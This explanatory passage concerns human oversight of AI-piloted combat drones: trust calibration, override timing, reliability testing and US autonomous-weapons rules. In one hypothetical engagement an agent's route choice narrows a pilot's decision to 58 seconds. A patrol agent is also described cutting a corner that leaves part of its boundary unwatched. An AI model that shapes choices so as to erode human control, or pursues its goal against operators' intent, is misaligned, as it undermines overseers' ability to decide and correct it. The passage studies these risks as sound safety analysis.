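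The effects could be larger or smaller in real combat, because the students had little at stake and the photographs posed no threat to them. None of the three experiments used an agent meant to find its own solutions.

### Showing the agent's plan, reasons and confidence

Dzindolet and colleagues found that when they explained why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it again and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Such an explanation can therefore reduce disuse but lead to overreliance.

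More specific information works better. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked information that the person had, such as what the commander wanted. One display showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also added the likely outcome and how uncertain the agent was.

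People chose better with each addition, and their trust in the agent rose, but their workload and response times did not. This is encouraging, although choosing between two plans before anything has moved is easier than judging a turn the aircraft has already begun.

The best evidence from aviation comes from a study of wing icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who tested 30 instructor pilots in a motion simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that detected icing and advised how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence in its current judgement, which changed during the flight. Pilots in the second group stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

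A changing confidence value helps because it shows the pilot when to be suspicious, whereas a general explanation only affects how much the pilot trusts the aid overall. But the value has to be accurate, and trained software can report high confidence in a situation unlike its training, which is when an operator most needs a warning. An air force would have to test the confidence display as carefully as it tests the agent.

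Operators might not ask for such displays. In a small survey of experts for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), two respondents wanted agents to offer explanations, and two said a history of good performance would make them trust an agent. Most respondents did not use autonomous systems, so their answers are weak evidence of what an experienced CCA operator would want.

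### Measuring pilots' trust in air combat

According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, the programme that produced the AI dogfights would measure, calibrate, increase and predict people's trust in combat autonomy. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because pilots who already trust an agent more than it deserves would need to trust it less.

One contractor, SoarTech, measured trust by combining physiological data with records of how pilots interacted with the system, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Such records can show behavior that a questionnaire might miss, such as a pilot who claims to trust the autonomy but still checks on it every two seconds.

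*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) measured pilots' trust in autonomy during real flight. Pilots worked on other combat tasks while agents appeared to control the aircraft through live combat manoeuvres. The experiment recorded the pilots' gaze, head movements, workload, performance and trust. Pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload when an attention aid helped them divide their time between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks.

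This setting is much closer to a CCA operator's than a laboratory test with photographs is. But greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. To test whether pilots can tell a fault from a good unexpected action, an experiment would have to include both and count how often pilots overrode each.

Trust also changes during a flight. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed list of factors cannot describe how people gain and lose trust, and they track it during autonomous flights. A single trust score taken at the end of a mission might not show when a pilot stopped checking the system.

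### Seconds to decide

Search calls for operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits. How far they can do so depends on the time they have, which is the time until the harm happens minus the time an override takes to work.

Suppose a CCA and a crewed fighter are flying straight at each other, each at 250 metres a second. At 15 km apart, they are 30 seconds from a collision. The operator's order takes two seconds to arrive, and the CCA needs about five more to get clear. That leaves the operator about 23 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide. If the CCA turns towards the fighter when they are 5 km apart, the operator has about three seconds. Nobody can judge a manoeuvre's merits in that time while flying a fighter, so the decision has to come from a collision monitor or a rule chosen in advance.

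The operator of a patrol usually has more time. If an agent takes a shortcut that leaves part of the boundary unwatched, several minutes may pass before the gap matters. In that time the operator can look at the planned route, ask what the agent has detected and perhaps let it finish. Search's advice is practical here, and an instant override would lose useful behaviour without improving safety.

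He sees a danger in leaving operators to decide during combat without guidance, because he expects them to fall back on intuition under stress and "throw out anything they don't understand". People would therefore have to do much of the judging before takeoff, by agreeing which unexpected actions they will accept and where. In flight, the operator would only need to recognise the situation, which manuals and training should teach them to do.

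### Making agents predictable

A rival approach is to build agents that rarely surprise their human teammates. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, has made demands in line with this approach. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) reports that she wrote that pilots must be able to trust the autonomy to work as intended and keep control of the drones even in chaotic battles. She also wanted operators involved in development early enough to learn how the aircraft should perform in a fight.

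The illustrative numbers support this approach. If engineers could cut the share of fault-free segments that surprise the operator from 5% to 1%, the chance that a surprise meant a fault would rise from 15% to 48%. The operator would face far fewer surprises and have much better reason to act on each one. Pilots who fly close together also rely on predicting each other's next move, and may have no time to ask about it.

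Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* claims that experienced fighter pilots help set the training objectives and check that the agents' behaviour matches real tactics. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes scoring uncrewed wingmen for naturalness and comfort, ideas taken from research on robots that move among people. It suggests testing the scores with military pilots in simulated combat. Until those tests are done, it remains possible that pilots would feel most comfortable beside an aircraft with mediocre tactics.

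*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes between predictable and legible movement. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly. The two can conflict, because a robot moving legibly may exaggerate its direction to rule out other goals. The operator who gave a CCA its order needs it to be predictable, but another fighter pilot who did not hear the order needs it to be legible.

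The strongest objection to predictability is that it can remove the advantage the air force is paying for. Search argues that a service unwilling to allow improvisation should buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles instead. An enemy may also learn to anticipate an agent that always flies as the textbook prescribes.

An agent could avoid some of this by announcing unusual manoeuvres. A turn shown on the pilot's display ten seconds in advance may no longer surprise the pilot. The announcement reveals nothing to the enemy, and the agent remains free to choose unusual manoeuvres. But the pilot has to read the announcement, and some manoeuvres, such as dodging a missile, cannot wait ten seconds.

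Engineers could also require an agent to be more predictable when it is closer to a crewed aircraft. Within 10 km, for example, it might fly only manoeuvres that its human teammates have practised with it. An odd turn there would very likely be a fault, and the operator should stop it. Farther away, the agent could improvise, so the same turn would be a much weaker reason to intervene.

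## Measuring how reliable an agent is at each task

To judge whether an odd turn is a mistake, an operator needs to know how often the agent fails at its current task. One failure rate for the whole aircraft would not help much, because an agent might almost never leave a rectangular patrol area but often leave an L-shaped one.

### Rating tasks instead of missions

Pilots qualify by mission, such as close air support or strike (attacks on planned targets), so a commander knows roughly what a pilot can do from the mission's name. Search argues that these names are misleading when the pilot is software. Someone who has flown close air support in the F-16 for 20 years might struggle to switch to the B-2 stealth bomber's mission. A trained agent has no concept of either mission and only turns inputs into outputs.

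He suggests that an agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to strike than to close air support in an area of another shape, though a pilot would expect the opposite. If the strike also takes place in a rectangle, many of the agent's inputs may resemble its training, whereas a new shape changes a task it performs throughout the flight. The example is hypothetical, and an agent trained on randomly shaped areas might easily cope with an L-shaped one. Still, the example shows why a human sense of a task's difficulty is a poor substitute for measuring the agent's reliability.

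Search therefore proposes rating risk by task, such as avoiding an airspace boundary, and expressing it as a probability. Before a flight, someone would compare the inputs expected that day with those in the agent's training.

Six years earlier, Livermore and Leonard had similarly advised testers to assess autonomy for a specific task over a set period and never for a whole system. They split a mission against enemy air defences into jamming radar, refuelling in the air, flying in formation and fitting in with other air traffic. Most of these tasks also occur in other missions, so testers could reuse some of the results.

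### Operating conditions and autonomy levels

For sorting tasks, Search names two existing tools that could help: operating conditions and a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems.

Developers of automated cars declare the conditions they designed a car for, such as weather, road types and speeds, and then test it within them. For a CCA on patrol, these conditions might include the shape of the area, the quality of the sensor data, the number of aircraft nearby and the state of the data link. A result such as "fails in fewer than 1% of patrols" means little without a description of the conditions on those patrols. Richard and colleagues note that roads are much easier to describe in advance than a military operation that an enemy is trying to disrupt.

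A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the autonomy-levels framework in the 2000s. It rates an uncrewed system on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Independence is the framework's main addition to a list of operating conditions. Two agents might patrol the same area equally well even though one needs an order every minute and the other every hour.

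The framework does not give a failure rate, and a rectangle and an L might receive almost the same difficulty score. Livermore and Leonard call arguments about levels of autonomy "unhelpful and counter-productive" for testing. Their criticism is fair if an agent is given a single overall level of autonomy, but testers still need to record how much human help it had.

### A small reliability table

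Search proposes that simulators give operators a "heatmap" of how reliable an agent is at different tasks. The table below is a small version with invented numbers. Each percentage is the chance that the agent fails during ten minutes of the task, if it receives every order it needs. The last two columns compare the orders the task needs in that time with the orders a busy fighter pilot can send.

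| Task | Rectangular area, good sensor data | L-shaped area, good sensor data | Rectangular area, poor sensor data | Orders needed | Orders available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the boundary | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Reach a point on time | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Track a moving vehicle | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 6 | 2 |

Suppose close air support consists of staying inside the boundary and tracking a vehicle, and the two tasks fail independently. With good sensor data, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.6% in the rectangle and 4% in the L, which is more than six times as high. A strike mission that consists of staying inside the boundary and reaching a point on time has a 0.3% chance of failure in the rectangle. That is half the risk of close air support there, so with these numbers the change of mission affects the risk less than the change of shape.

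The pilot in the table can send an order every five minutes, as in Search's example of a high-speed interception. His manual would rate a task as harder for the agent when few orders are available compared with the number it needs. Tracking the vehicle needs six and the pilot can send two, so four are missing. If each missing order has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the total chance of failure in the rectangle with good sensor data is

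$$1-(1-0.005)(1-0.01)^4\approx 4.4\%$$

This is almost nine times the 0.5% in the table. An operator on the ground who could send all six orders would keep the risk at 0.5%, so the rating describes the agent and its operator together. A pilot who also had to direct a second aircraft could send fewer orders to each.

All these numbers depend on what testers count as a failure. An aircraft may stay inside its patrol area but almost leave it several times. Livermore and Leonard would let an evaluator mark an agent down for flying "too close for comfort" to a boundary, even if it never crossed. Richard and colleagues also want testers to judge the whole path, because an acceptable result can hide unsafe steps.

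### How many runs a number needs

Suppose testers run an agent n times at one task in one set of conditions, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Completing 300 runs without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and completing 3,000 supports the claim that it is below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

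A table of ten tasks in ten sets of conditions has 100 cells. Testing each cell 300 times takes 30,000 runs, or 5,000 hours if each run lasts ten minutes. A simulator running 100 copies at once at normal speed could finish in 50 hours, but no test programme could fly 5,000 hours for each version of the software. The Have Remy project flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. Even if all of them had been repeats of one task without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate for that task was probably below 3%.

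A large table will also contain some lucky results. If the agent's true failure rate were 1% in all 100 cells, about five cells would still show no failures in 300 runs. A planner looking for the safest task would probably pick one of those five.

Testers can save runs by finding out which conditions matter. Livermore and Leonard recommend a series of experiments that begins with many factors and then concentrates on the ones that affect performance. If wind made no difference, testers could combine the cells that differ only in wind. Reducing ten sets of conditions to four would cut the total from 30,000 runs to 12,000.

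### When the bound is too optimistic

The rule assumes that runs are independent. If the agent is a frozen policy and the simulator contains no randomness, 300 runs from the same starting point will produce the same flight 300 times and provide no more evidence than one run.

A milder version of this problem is much harder to notice. Suppose the testers build 30 scenarios and run ten slightly different versions of each. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent runs these are worth:

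$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much information as about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Cutting a four-hour flight into 24 ten-minute runs causes a similar problem, because an early navigation error can affect all the later runs. Richard and colleagues warn that such correlations make results look more certain than they are, even when the average is right.

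The bound also applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs in rectangular areas without a failure, but one in ten of its real patrols is in an L-shaped area, where it fails 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the 1% bound.

Even a condition that testers included can be too broad. Richard and colleagues imagine software that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one could miss the dangerous proposal. For an aircraft, the category "L-shaped area" could likewise include both an area with a notch over empty desert and one with a notch around an airliner route.

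An enemy can make an agent fail more often than it did in testing by choosing the conditions it faces. Suppose a certain pattern of false radar signals confuses the agent and would occur by chance in one run in 1,000. Three hundred random tests have a 74% chance of missing it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern could reproduce it on every mission and defeat the agent almost every time. Testers can play the enemy and search for such patterns, but they can't calculate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because others with more time or better equipment might still find one.

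### From the simulator to the aircraft

Livermore and Leonard expect testers to run most test points in simulation and fly only the most important ones. The resulting bound applies to the agent in the simulator. Real wind, sensors and delays will differ somewhat from the simulated ones, and the agent may have learned behaviour that works only because of errors in the simulator. DARPA found some differences between simulation and flight when it first flew AI agents on the X-62A.

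Testers can't make enough flights to check a low failure rate directly. After 3,000 clean runs in the simulator, they might make 30 clean flights, which support only a claim that the failure rate is below 10%. They can learn more by comparing the simulator's predictions with measurements from those flights. Suppose the simulator predicts how close the aircraft will come to the boundary on each flight, and is never wrong by more than 200 metres. If the agent always turns with at least 500 metres to spare in the simulator, its clean record there is believable for those conditions. If it often turns with only 100 metres to spare, some of its clean runs could have been failures in the air.

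Engineers can also test an agent in steps between pure simulation and full flight. They can run the agent on the aircraft's own computer while the simulator feeds it sensor data. They can also fly a real aircraft towards a simulated one, so that the agent reacts to traffic without risking a collision. Livermore and Leonard recommend this method and suggest testing the real sensors separately. The method could still miss a failure that occurs only when the agent receives imperfect sensor data. Search wants operators to consider how sensor data in training compares with that on live missions.

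Even tests in a very accurate simulator can measure the wrong thing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to operational performance. For example, an agent that holds its altitude to within ten metres may still be of little use to the fighter it accompanies.

Col. Helfrich's office ran the CCA software thousands of times in simulation before the flights of February 2026. Outsiders cannot apply the 3/n rule to those results without knowing how many runs and failures each task had.

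### Inputs unlike the training data

If an aircraft could detect that it had left its tested conditions, its operator would know not to rely on the table. The simplest detector stores the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and raises an alarm when an input falls outside its range.

Checking only whether each value is within its training range misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose an agent trained at speeds of 150 to 300 metres a second and altitudes of 1,000 to 10,000 metres, but all its fast flights were high. A flight at 290 metres a second and 1,000 metres would pass the check, although the agent never trained on that combination. A better detector also learns which values usually occur together and measures how far the current combination is from them. Another method is to train several versions of the agent and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar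 inputs, but this requires more computing power on the aircraft.

A sensitive detector can produce many false alarms. If it checks once a second and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the operator will receive about 3.6 false alarms an hour from each aircraft. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it will then miss more of the inputs that matter. At either setting, the operator can't use the detector to determine whether the agent will fail, because an agent may handle a new situation well or make a mistake in a familiar one.

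Planners can avoid many surprises of this kind before takeoff. They know the shape of the patrol area, so if they compared the day's expected inputs with the training data, they would notice the L-shaped area in time to change it or choose another agent. The in-flight detector would then mainly have to catch what planners could not know, such as a corner that closes during the patrol or a new kind of jamming.

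### After a software update

Search points out that even a perfectly trained agent can have a bug in its latest software update. Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a neural network can change any of its internal numbers, so correcting an agent's behavior in L-shaped areas could make it worse in rectangular ones, where it previously had 3,000 clean runs.

Repeating every test after every update would be safest. This might be feasible in a simulator, but repeating the flights would take much longer. Richard and colleagues describe rules for deciding which earlier evidence remains valid after a given change. A new map colour on the operator's tablet should not affect how well the agent stays within its boundary, although it could affect how quickly the operator notices a problem. After retraining, the old results are at best a guide to what to check first.

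Testers can find many of the differences between a new agent and the approved version by keeping a copy of the approved version and giving both the same recorded inputs. If the two make the same choices in 2,900 of 3,000 recorded situations, testers can examine the other 100 first. Richard and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for systems that keep information from earlier missions. Such a system can change its behaviour without an update, so testers cannot tell from its version number whether the test results still apply.

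Moving an agent to another aircraft may also require new tests, even if its code stays the same. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting an AI model for different platforms. Pope and colleagues saw tiny differences between graphics processors change the winner of a simulated dogfight. So although a shared interface lets the Air Force move agents between CCAs, it can't assume that an agent's reliability table still holds on the new aircraft.

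### What US test guidance covers

The same manual governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It requires testing to keep pace with changes to the AI model and to continue after the system enters service. Testers must also have independent data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. For a patrol agent, this could be a set of area shapes that its developers have not used.

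As issued in December 2024, however, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled pictures of aircraft. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department plans to extend it when test procedures for those methods mature. The Air Force has not named the methods behind its CCA agents, but the dogfighting agents in DARPA's programmes used reinforcement learning. If the CCA agents do too, the manual does not cover the part of the software that determines where the aircraft flies.

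The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, is closer to Search's proposal. Its recommended methods include quantified risks and task-based certifications. But the guidebook is only advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains that guidebooks help testers do what instructions and manuals require.

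Richard and colleagues examined 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They concluded that this record does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave in service. Narrower claims may be possible, such as that an agent performs one role in stated conditions and that its results vary within a set limit from run to run. Where evidence is missing, they want a named person to be responsible for the remaining risk and the approval to state when it expires.

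The paper concerns command-and-control software built on large general-purpose models. Its conclusions come from comparing documents rather than testing systems, and it does not cover classified practice. Still, it reaches the idea of task-by-task evidence by a different route than Search did, which makes it more credible that the problem is not limited to one aircraft.

### Qualifying an agent like a student pilot

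An older proposal would have instructors qualify an agent in stages. Nicholas Helms, a test pilot who had flown the F-16 and MQ-9, described it in an article that the journal *Over the Horizon* reposted around the start of 2019. The agent would first get the equivalent of a licence by showing that it can take off, fly and land safely. Engineers would check its safety rules with the methods used for the F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

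Next the agent learns coordination rules for what to do around other aircraft. Examples from Helms include holding where it is told and staying 20 nautical miles to the side of any other aircraft. The human instructor still decides when to act, for instance when to attack. The agent learns these timing rules last because they depend on experience with the earlier rules. Throughout, instructors let unexpected behaviour continue within safe limits to judge the outcome.

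Livermore and Leonard offer a grading scheme adapted from a pilot training syllabus. Evaluators grade the agent from 0 to 4 on elements such as decision making, navigation and emergency management. A separate grade, "dangerous", fails the agent and ends the test immediately. Livermore and Leonard suggest using several evaluators because the grades are partly subjective.

Testing in stages means that testers need not spend 300 runs on an attack manoeuvre when the agent cannot yet stay in its area. Instructors may also notice a bad habit, such as waiting too long before each turn, that never appears in a count of failures.

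The weakness is that an instructor can learn much more about a person than about an agent from a few good performances. Ten clean landings support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. An instructor can accept a student on similar evidence because he or she knows from long experience how people with that training usually cope with a new runway or a stronger wind. Instructors have no comparable experience with a new agent. Helms recognises this and writes that even years of reliable behaviour in one context do not make an agent predictable in another.

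An agent's licence would therefore have to list the tasks, the conditions and the software version it covers, and the reliability table could supply the evidence for each entry. An agent is easier to examine than a student pilot in one respect, because one set of results can cover a whole fleet of identical aircraft running the same software, while every new pilot has to take the test. However, if the test misses a fault in the software, every aircraft in the fleet will have it.

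## Weapons release and responsibility

A long record of clean patrols might persuade a commander to let an agent choose its own route. Once the aircraft carries missiles, people must also decide what it may shoot at and answer for the result. Search leaves selecting targets and using weapons to people. The US military's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

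### The state of the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to issue the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and required yearly reviews afterwards. Searches up to early December 2026 found no reissued directive and no report that the Pentagon had missed the deadline. An unpublished version could exist, so the wording below, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), may no longer be in force.

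Some senators tried to influence the rewrite. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter a week after the memorandum that a rapid update could shorten testing and leave commanders and operators less room to exercise judgement over force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's main standard into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If Congress passed that text, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard on its own.

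### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition covers weapons that can start an attack without an operator's approval, even if the operator can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

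A weapon ordered to attack a particular flight of four enemy jets remains semi-autonomous, because that flight is a specific target group. A model of aircraft is not a specific target group, so a weapon ordered to attack any jet of that model is autonomous, even if the same four jets are the only ones in the sky.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, and rank the ones the operator has selected. It can also choose when to fire, so nobody has to press a trigger at the moment of launch.

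The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, and that of a semi-autonomous weapon on what people intend it to do, so a weapon could fit both. A CCA would fit both if its software could pick its own targets but the Air Force planned to use it only against targets that an operator had picked. The rules on review partly settle this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which people intend it to work autonomously. It remains unclear how they treat a capability that the software has but nobody plans to use.

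The military must design both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense at the time of the 2023 revision that the directive prohibits no particular weapon system. A commander could exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing where and when the weapon may operate. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

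Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must agree again before the weapon enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review if the military need is urgent.

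### Where a CCA fits

If a person selects the target and the agent chooses only the route, position and sensor use, the CCA is semi-autonomous under these definitions, however freely the agent flies. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it applies to a CCA that carries only cameras once the ground crew loads a missile.

The table applies the 2023 text to five possible orders. The Pentagon has not published a classification like this for the CCA.

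| Order to the agent | Kind of weapon system | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that jet | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack those four jets in whatever order works best | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any enemy fighter that enters this area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down any missile fired at you, while an operator supervises | Autonomous | No, because it defends an uncrewed aircraft against equipment |
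| Jam any enemy radar that switches on | Autonomous | No, if the jamming is non-lethal and affects only equipment |

The review covers the weapon system, not the individual order. A CCA designed to carry out the third order would need approval even if its operators usually gave the first. An update to the agent could add the ability to carry out that order without changing the airframe, and the aircraft would then need a review it had not needed before.

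The Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous, but the term may refer to how they fly. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people routinely mix up the terms for levels of autonomy. Outsiders cannot easily check the official classification. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review for lethal autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

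Software far from the aircraft could also select the targets. Suppose a program at an operations centre assigns targets to 20 CCAs, and each aircraft attacks only those it receives. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a program as an autonomous weapon in its own right if no operator has to intervene. This would close an important loophole, but it would not help much if an officer had to approve the target list and did so without reading it.

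### One engagement

An agent that never selects a target can still influence the selection. In a hypothetical example, two aircraft appear 150 km from a friendly tanker and fly towards it side by side, 4 km apart, at 250 metres a second. If they are enemy fighters, they can fire on the tanker from 60 km, which they will reach in 360 seconds. An F-22 pilot orders a CCA to identify them and prepare to attack.

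The pilot's approval takes two seconds to reach the CCA, and the CCA's missile then needs 60 seconds to arrive. The pilot therefore has to decide within 298 seconds of the aircraft appearing.

The agent could fly straight at them and be ready in 120 seconds, but it takes 240 seconds to approach from the side because a fighter's radar mainly covers the area ahead. It also keeps its own radar off, since the enemy could detect the signal, and relies on an infrared sensor. Both choices are sensible. The sensor identifies the nearer aircraft as an enemy fighter but does not identify the other, which is almost directly behind the first.

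The agent now asks for permission to fire at the fighter. The pilot has 58 seconds left to decide. Flying round for a better look at the other aircraft would take 90 seconds, so the pilot has to approve the shot or accept the danger to the tanker. If the agent had taken the direct route, the pilot would have had 178 seconds, enough for a second look with 88 seconds to spare.

The agent's position also affects which aircraft the missile could hit. Suppose the missile turns on its own radar 15 km from the target, and the radar covers 10 degrees to either side. At that distance, it covers about 2.6 km to each side of the fighter. In a head-on attack, the unidentified aircraft would be 4 km to one side, outside the radar's coverage. From the CCA's position, the unidentified aircraft is behind the fighter and within the radar's coverage, so the missile could home in on it by mistake.

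Under the directive, missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. Human pilots learn these procedures in training. If the agent chooses the launch position, someone has to build the procedures into the agent, for example by forbidding it to request a shot when a second aircraft is in the missile's expected view.

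In the example, only the pilot selects a target, so the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could still apply. But by the time the pilot sees a request, the agent has already ruled out the safer shot and the second look. To avoid this, the agent could show both routes at the start and how much time each would leave for a decision. A pilot who can give only one order every five minutes might miss that message, and could easily miss the 58-second window too.

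### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know it through Bloomberg's reporting, which appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates the action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

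When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official described current practice and the chapter describes the future, so both statements can be true, but they give the human different roles. A person who monitors can stop an attack but does not have to approve it, so the attack goes ahead if that person is distracted.

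"Initiates actions" is also broad. It covers a CCA turning towards a new radar contact while its operator watches, and also a CCA firing at that contact. The official's phrase "critical operational decisions" is similarly imprecise. In the tanker example, it surely covers approving the shot, but it may not cover the choice of route that left the pilot 58 seconds.

Bloomberg also quotes the doctrine's warnings about relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and about the "serious moral and legal dilemmas" of using AI alone. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

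### A person approves every engagement

Requiring a person to approve each attack is valuable because people may know things that nobody put into the software. The pilot may remember that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, or that an airline route crosses the area. Approval also limits the damage from a faulty update. If every CCA in the fleet began to mistake a type of airliner for a bomber, each mistaken attack would still need a person's consent. According to NDTV, Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, insisted in a dispute with the department that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

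Requiring human approval makes attacks depend on a working link. An enemy who jams it can stop every CCA from attacking, although the aircraft could still evade missiles or fly home. A human can also approve an attack on the wrong target. In 1988, after a few minutes of confusion, the captain of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* approved the shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was a fighter diving towards the ship, although the ship's own systems had recorded it climbing.

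Supporters of human approval can reply that the captain needed better information and more time, and that software given the same wrong information might have fired sooner. That is fair, but it implies that a final yes or no is not much of a safeguard by itself, especially since people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice.

### A commander delegates authority within limits

Commanders could instead decide before takeoff what the agent may attack. A commander might authorise CCAs to fire at any aircraft that launches a missile inside a certain area during the next 30 minutes. The commander may have hours to decide, with legal advice and a full picture of the air traffic, while the pilot in the tanker example had less than a minute. The authorisation would also still apply if jamming cut communications. Navies already let some defensive guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, because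 a crew could not approve each shot in time.

CSIS wants the US military to begin such experiments in training, and argues that waiting carries risks because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. But CSIS also says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. Which statement is right affects the case for starting quickly, but not the case for learning in exercises.

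The main danger is that the situation changes after the commander has decided. An airliner that was 70 km outside the area at the last check could be inside it five minutes later. For a short attack over empty sea, a commander can probably describe in advance everything the agent will meet. Over a region with civilian flights, the limits would have to be much tighter, and the agent would need a reliable way to recognise an airliner. The commander's decision is closer to choosing the target personally when the area is smaller and the time is shorter.

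### Synthesized Command and Control

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that a human veto at the end is not enough, because by the time an AI requests approval, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person few options. The pilot with 58 seconds is in this position. They propose building the commander's intent into the software so that it influences every decision from the beginning.

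They describe an agent's behaviour as a mixture of parts that change slowly and parts that change quickly, much as a sound is a mixture of low and high notes. The intent then works like the settings on an equaliser:

$$S(f)=W(f)\,A(f)$$

Here f is how often a part of the behaviour changes, A is what the agent would do by itself, W is the weight that the commander's priorities give to each part, and S is what the agent actually does. Protecting the tanker is a slow part because it stays the same throughout the mission, while reacting to a new radar contact is a fast part. In an exercise, the commander might keep the weight on slow parts at 1 and cut the weight on fast parts to 0.3, so that the agent sticks to its task and reacts less sharply to surprises.

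In the tanker example, the commander's priorities could have included keeping unidentified aircraft out of the missile's view. The agent would then have considered this when choosing its route, without having to stop and ask. This position addresses the choices that come before a shot more directly than any other in the debate.

The mathematics is less convincing. How quickly a behaviour changes is a poor guide to how much a commander cares about it. Dodging a missile and deciding to fire one are both fast reactions, but a commander might want to allow the first freely and restrict the second severely. A weight that depends only on f would be similar for both. The article also uses S for the agent's actual behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in a diagram caption, and it reports no test. Even with better mathematics, people would have to express their intentions as numbers,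 which is what led the patrol agent to leave part of its boundary unwatched.

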